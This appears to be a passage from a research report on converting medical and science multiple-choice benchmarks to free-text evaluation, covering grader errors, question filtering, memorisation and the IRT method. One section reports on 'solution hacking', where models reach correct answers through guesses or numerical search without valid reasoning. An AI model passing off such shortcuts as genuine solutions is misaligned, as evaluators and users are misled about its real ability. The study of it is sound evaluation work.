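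The other eight wrong answers are among about 815 that passed. Nobody has a reason to reread any particular one, and a random check of 100 would miss all eight about a third of the time. The final report would then give an error rate of 4.2% instead of the true 5%. The missed errors might be unusually dangerous, even though there are few of them. In the Polish study, model graders passed answers that contained the expected content along with a serious mistake, which a patient following the whole answer would also follow.

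An evaluator can reduce this risk by making the grader stricter and having physicians review the answers it rejects, since it may reject more correct ones. Physicians also need to check a sample of the accepted answers, especially those about doses, emergencies and drugs that a patient must not take. The grader can't be relied on to choose that sample, because in the German results the models that agreed best with physicians never expressed uncertainty.

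## What is lost or left open when a benchmark is converted to free text

Deleting the options from a multiple-choice question rarely leaves a good free-text question. Someone has to decide whether the stem still works without the options, what kind of answer it now requires, and which answers to accept. Many questions are dropped in the process.

### Converting one question

One MedQA question describes a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding. Her doctor hears a high-pitched murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone, which suggests a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The stem asks which of the following abnormalities is linked to the most likely cause. The options are a deletion on chromosome 22 (at a site called 22q11), a deletion on chromosome 7, exposure to lithium in the womb, and maternal alcohol consumption. An evaluator could convert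 it in five steps:

1. Cover the options. Even a knowledgeable doctor can't settle on one answer, because this heart defect has many causes, including Down's syndrome. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the question to its original question bank and found that the current version has an extra finding. The infant shows tetany, a muscle spasm, when someone takes her blood pressure. Tetany suggests low calcium, and with the heart defect it points to the chromosome 22 deletion.
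2. Rewrite the stem. The list showed what kind of answer the examiner wanted, so the new wording has to do the same. It might ask, "What syndrome, genetic change or exposure before birth best explains both the murmur and the tetany?" Asking "Which chromosome deletion?" would be shorter, but it would rule out lithium and alcohol.
3. Fix the level of detail. The evaluator might reject "a genetic disorder" as too vague and accept "22q11 deletion" without a more exact position on the chromosome.
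4. List the acceptable answers. "DiGeorge syndrome" and "velocardiofacial syndrome" are both names for the condition this deletion causes. "Underactive parathyroid glands" would explain the tetany but not the murmur, so it belongs on a list of wrong answers.
5. Have an expert check the result. CHARGE syndrome, a rarer condition, can also combine a heart defect with low calcium. The expert must either accept it or add a finding that excludes it.

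The expert check matters because many apparent model errors come from faults in the question. OpenAI's o1 answered 63 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions incorrectly. Liu and colleagues found that 14 of these depended on a missing figure and another 12 had ambiguities that the original question banks have since corrected. They audited only the questions o1 got wrong, so they would have missed any faulty question it answered correctly with the help of the options. Without the options, o1 might get some of those questions wrong too.

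Models cannot yet replace the expert. Neither o1 nor o3-mini explicitly pointed out a fault in any of the 26 questions, and GPT-5.2 noticed only a few. A single expert may not be enough either. The physician who reviewed 150 questions for Bazoge could not judge six because they were outside the physician's field. Another four lacked context because they had originally followed other questions about the same patient.

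### How many questions survive

| Benchmark | Who or what selected the questions | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing questions (Mee and colleagues) | Three physicians | 71 of 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (Chandak and colleagues) | Two annotators | 126 of 198 (64%) |
| MMLU-Pro (Chandak and colleagues) | A model, then two annotators | Roughly 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (Raman and colleagues) | A program that searched for phrases | 7,130 of 12,032 (59%) |
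| Suite including ARC and MedMCQA (Raman and colleagues) | The same program | 62.81% |
| MedQA (Cocchieri and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, which also rewrote questions | 1,259 of 1,273 (99%) |

The 28% is an estimate based on a sample. Chandak and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each MMLU-Pro question would work without its options, on a scale of 1 to 10. About 5,500 of the 12,000 questions scored 8 or more. The annotators then reviewed 800 of these, spread across subjects, and kept the 493 that both annotators rated as specific enough and as having a single answer. If the same share of all 5,500 passed, about 3,400 would remain, or 28% of the 12,000. Most of the loss came from DeepSeek-V3's ratings, before human review.

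Raman and colleagues' program would have rejected the question about the infant because it removes every stem that contains "which of the following". They acknowledge that the program probably discarded some convertible questions. It can also keep a vague stem that contains none of the listed phrases. The 62.81% is a share of questions that the suite's creators had already screened for free-text use, so the share of the original benchmarks is lower.

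These figures depend as much on the selection method as on the benchmark. MMLU-Pro lost two-fifths of its questions under one method and nearly three-quarters under another. Rewriting keeps far more questions than filtering, but a lenient rewriter can leave in ambiguous ones, as probably happened with MedQA.

Conversion also removes more questions from some subjects than from others. Questions in engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry often have numerical answers, so Chandak and colleagues' selection kept more of them. It removed many questions in law, psychology and history. A medical benchmark would probably lose more questions about treatment than about diagnosis, because several treatments are often reasonable.

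### A format gap measured on the survivors

Measuring the format gap only on questions that pass the filter removes much of the ambiguity, but the result may not apply to the rest of the benchmark. On the UK licensing questions, GPT-4 scored 20 points lower overall without the options, but only 7 points lower on diagnosis questions. A filter that removed most of the treatment questions would have moved the measured gap towards 7 points. Part of that reduction would be justified, but the filter would also have removed questions on which the options helped GPT-4 choose a single answer.

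A filter that favours calculation questions could instead make the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores larger than it is for the whole benchmark, because on these questions a model can test each option in an equation.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and 300 of the questions can be converted to free text. On those 300 it scores 85% with options and 70% without, a difference of 45 correct answers. The other 700 questions account for 545 of its 800 correct answers, and there is no direct evidence of how many of those depended on the options. Subtracting 15 points from the original 80% would assume that removing the options lowers accuracy by the same amount on the unconverted questions.

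Evaluators can partly check that assumption by comparing multiple-choice scores on the two groups of questions. A large difference would show that the questions kept for free text are unusually easy or hard, but similar scores wouldn't prove that the answer options help equally in both groups.

Chandak and colleagues also ranked models on the unfiltered benchmarks, reasoning that unanswerable questions add noise but may not matter for comparing models. However, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably in the rankings when they answered the full MMLU-Pro in free text, and there was no such drop on the filtered questions. The discarded questions evidently affected some models more than others, possibly because they were ambiguous or covered a different mix of subjects.

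### Shortcuts that remain without options

A model that never sees the options can't recognise the correct answer among them, eliminate the wrong ones or follow a pattern in their wording. But it can still answer correctly without the knowledge or reasoning the examiner meant to test.

A model can still recall a memorised answer after a benchmark is converted to free text. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for questions from 12 benchmarks and found 45% of their MMLU sample online. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the others. This gap only suggests memorisation, because questions that circulate online may also cover more familiar material. Also, in eight of the 12 benchmarks, models scored slightly or moderately lower on the questions found online.

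A model can still get free-text answers right by guessing. If 60% of an exam's patients with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack, a model that always answers "heart attack" for them will be right 60% of the time. Evaluators usually treat the chance score in free text as zero, so they don't correct for this. Some stems also contain their own options. One law question that passed Raman and colleagues' phrase search asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law. A model that picks one at random has an even chance of being right.

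A stem can also contain a cue strong enough to give away the answer by itself. In the question about the infant, a model might associate tetany and a heart murmur with DiGeorge syndrome without using the rest of the history. Doctors use such associations too, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. An evaluator could test what a model relies on by giving it the question with and without the tetany. A model that confidently named the same syndrome both times would not be using the finding that settles the diagnosis.

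Finally, a model can still use elimination when it isn't given a list of options. Bazoge saw small models invent their own options and choose among them. To answer correctly, however, they first had to come up with the right answer, as a doctor does.

### Right answers by invalid methods

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to count how often models reach correct answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems through shortcuts, which they call "solution hacking". A model does this when it replaces the essential step of a problem with something like a numerical search or a guess, and never properly establishes the answer. They don't count using a different method from the official solution, or eliminating listed options, which they treat as legitimate.

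Experts with PhDs in the relevant subject labelled 300 solutions as clean or hacked without seeing the automatic verdict. The researchers used these labels to develop and test a panel of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel received each problem and solution but not the reference answer, and the majority vote determined the verdict. If one of the three models had written the solution, the panel flagged it only if the other two both did.

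The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The two harder sets included solutions from weaker models than the textbook set did. Among solutions from only the strongest version in each model family, the last two figures fall to 16.1% and 26.3%, still far above the textbook figure.

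These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. The table shows how shortcuts affected the scores of six of the 11 models on the two harder sets combined.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
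| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but falls to third when flagged answers don't count. Part of Gemini's low rate may come from the stricter voting rule for panel members.

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts had labelled as hacked and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean ones. With those error rates, however, the panel would undercount only when more than about 30% of solutions are hacked, and would overcount when fewer are. Most of the rates for correct answers are below 30%. The error rates may not carry over exactly, since the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many flagged solutions, but the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

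The definition also leaves room for disagreement. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer, though the search isn't valid evidence of the skill the problem was meant to test. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study doesn't measure how often experts would disagree about such cases.

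In a second experiment, models were instructed to avoid shortcuts and could decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from flagged answers. The instructions also made models give up on some problems they could solve properly, especially in physics.

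*Right Answer, Wrong Method* contains no medical questions. Its closest parallel to guessing the most common diagnosis is in chemistry, where 60% of the hacks involved proposing a plausible answer, often from memory, and checking only that it fitted the data. A doctor does something similar when they recognise a disease and then check that the findings fit. This becomes a problem when another disease fits equally well and nobody rules it out.

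*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) is more reassuring about reasoning that contains mistakes. It examined 24 reasoning traces that had a correct answer and at least one error. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. In the rest, the errors were in side explorations or supplementary claims, were later repaired by the model, or were miscalculations that didn't affect the result. The two findings are compatible because a model can take a shortcut, such as searching for primes, without making a false step.

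### Designs between the two formats

Delaying the options lets an evaluator keep questions whose answers are too complicated for a program to grade. Raman and colleagues used this design for questions that ask for both a decision and a reason. They consider it useful mainly for models that can answer with a letter immediately, since a reasoning model can still eliminate options once the list appears. They recommend reporting the reasoning and the selection separately.

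Very short answers work best with questions written for that format from the start. Questions in SimpleQA, a factual benchmark, had to have one indisputable short answer that would not change over time. Many medical facts meet that requirement but many treatment decisions do not, so a benchmark of only such questions would have the same bias towards certain subjects as a heavily filtered one.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose another design, in which the model chooses an option and explains its choice. In their example, the question is what heat, light and sound are forms of. The model picks "fuel" but explains that all three are forms of energy, so its mistake was evidently in choosing the letter. A grader can give partial credit for the explanation, or use it to detect a right choice made for a bad reason. But the explanation is free text, so grading is again difficult, and it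 may not reflect how the model made its choice.

Reporting results for the same questions in both formats takes more work but is the most informative approach. The results should include the number of questions a model answered correctly in both formats, only with answer options, only without them, and in neither, because two averages can't show how often the options helped and how often they hurt.

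### Choosing a format by purpose

Free text is better for testing whether a model can name a diagnosis, recall a drug or calculate a dose without help. Multiple choice is better when the real task also provides a list, such as when a model ranks search results. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber also recommend multiple choice for reading comprehension and for checking objective facts, but consider it poor for subjective questions and for testing writing.

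Multiple choice also has advantages when no reliable grader exists. Two evaluators with the same responses and the same rule for extracting letters will get the same score, and a vague reply can't earn credit. Some tasks suit neither format. Answer matching works poorly for summaries, translations and computer programs, which have too many acceptable versions. Chandak and colleagues suggest grading some of these tasks with rubrics and others by running the code.

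Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber cite these advantages in arguing that multiple choice should be repaired instead of abandoned. They argue that grading long answers, whether by people or models, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to manipulate. Their proposed repairs come mostly from education. They recommend that question-writers follow a checklist, use the same author or process for keys and distractors, and keep adding new questions that models can't have memorised. They also want evaluators to penalise wrong guesses and include pairs of questions with the same options but different answers, so that a model that ignores the stem must get one of each pair wrong.

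They also recommend item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to find faulty questions. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 2, a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of success and a model with ability 0 has a 12% chance. If *a* is negative, stronger models do worse, which suggests a wrong answer key or a misleading stem. A simple success rate would not reveal this, because a question that only the best model can answer has the same rate as one that only the worst model can answer.

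### What repairs have achieved so far

To test how well some existing repairs worked, the *BenchMarker* audit used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark against 19 question-writing rules. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking.

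Repairs to multiple-choice benchmarks often fixed one fault and introduced another. In MMLU-Pro, 22% of questions had a distractor that was also correct, up from 10% in MMLU. One question has "zero" as its key and "does not change" as a distractor, which mean the same thing in that question. GoldenSwag reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. When three recent models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA questions, 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

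These percentages are approximate because the best single model for detecting broken rules agreed only moderately with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.53. Still, the audit lets benchmark designers check a repair before they publish it, and *BenchMarker* recommends repeating it after each round of changes.

When the stem is clear and only the distractors are faulty, converting a question to free text can be simpler than fixing its options. Without its options, the MMLU-Pro question no longer has a second correct choice, and a competent matcher should accept either "zero" or "does not change". But a question that asks which of five particular drugs is safest in pregnancy becomes a different question without its list, so it needs good distractors.
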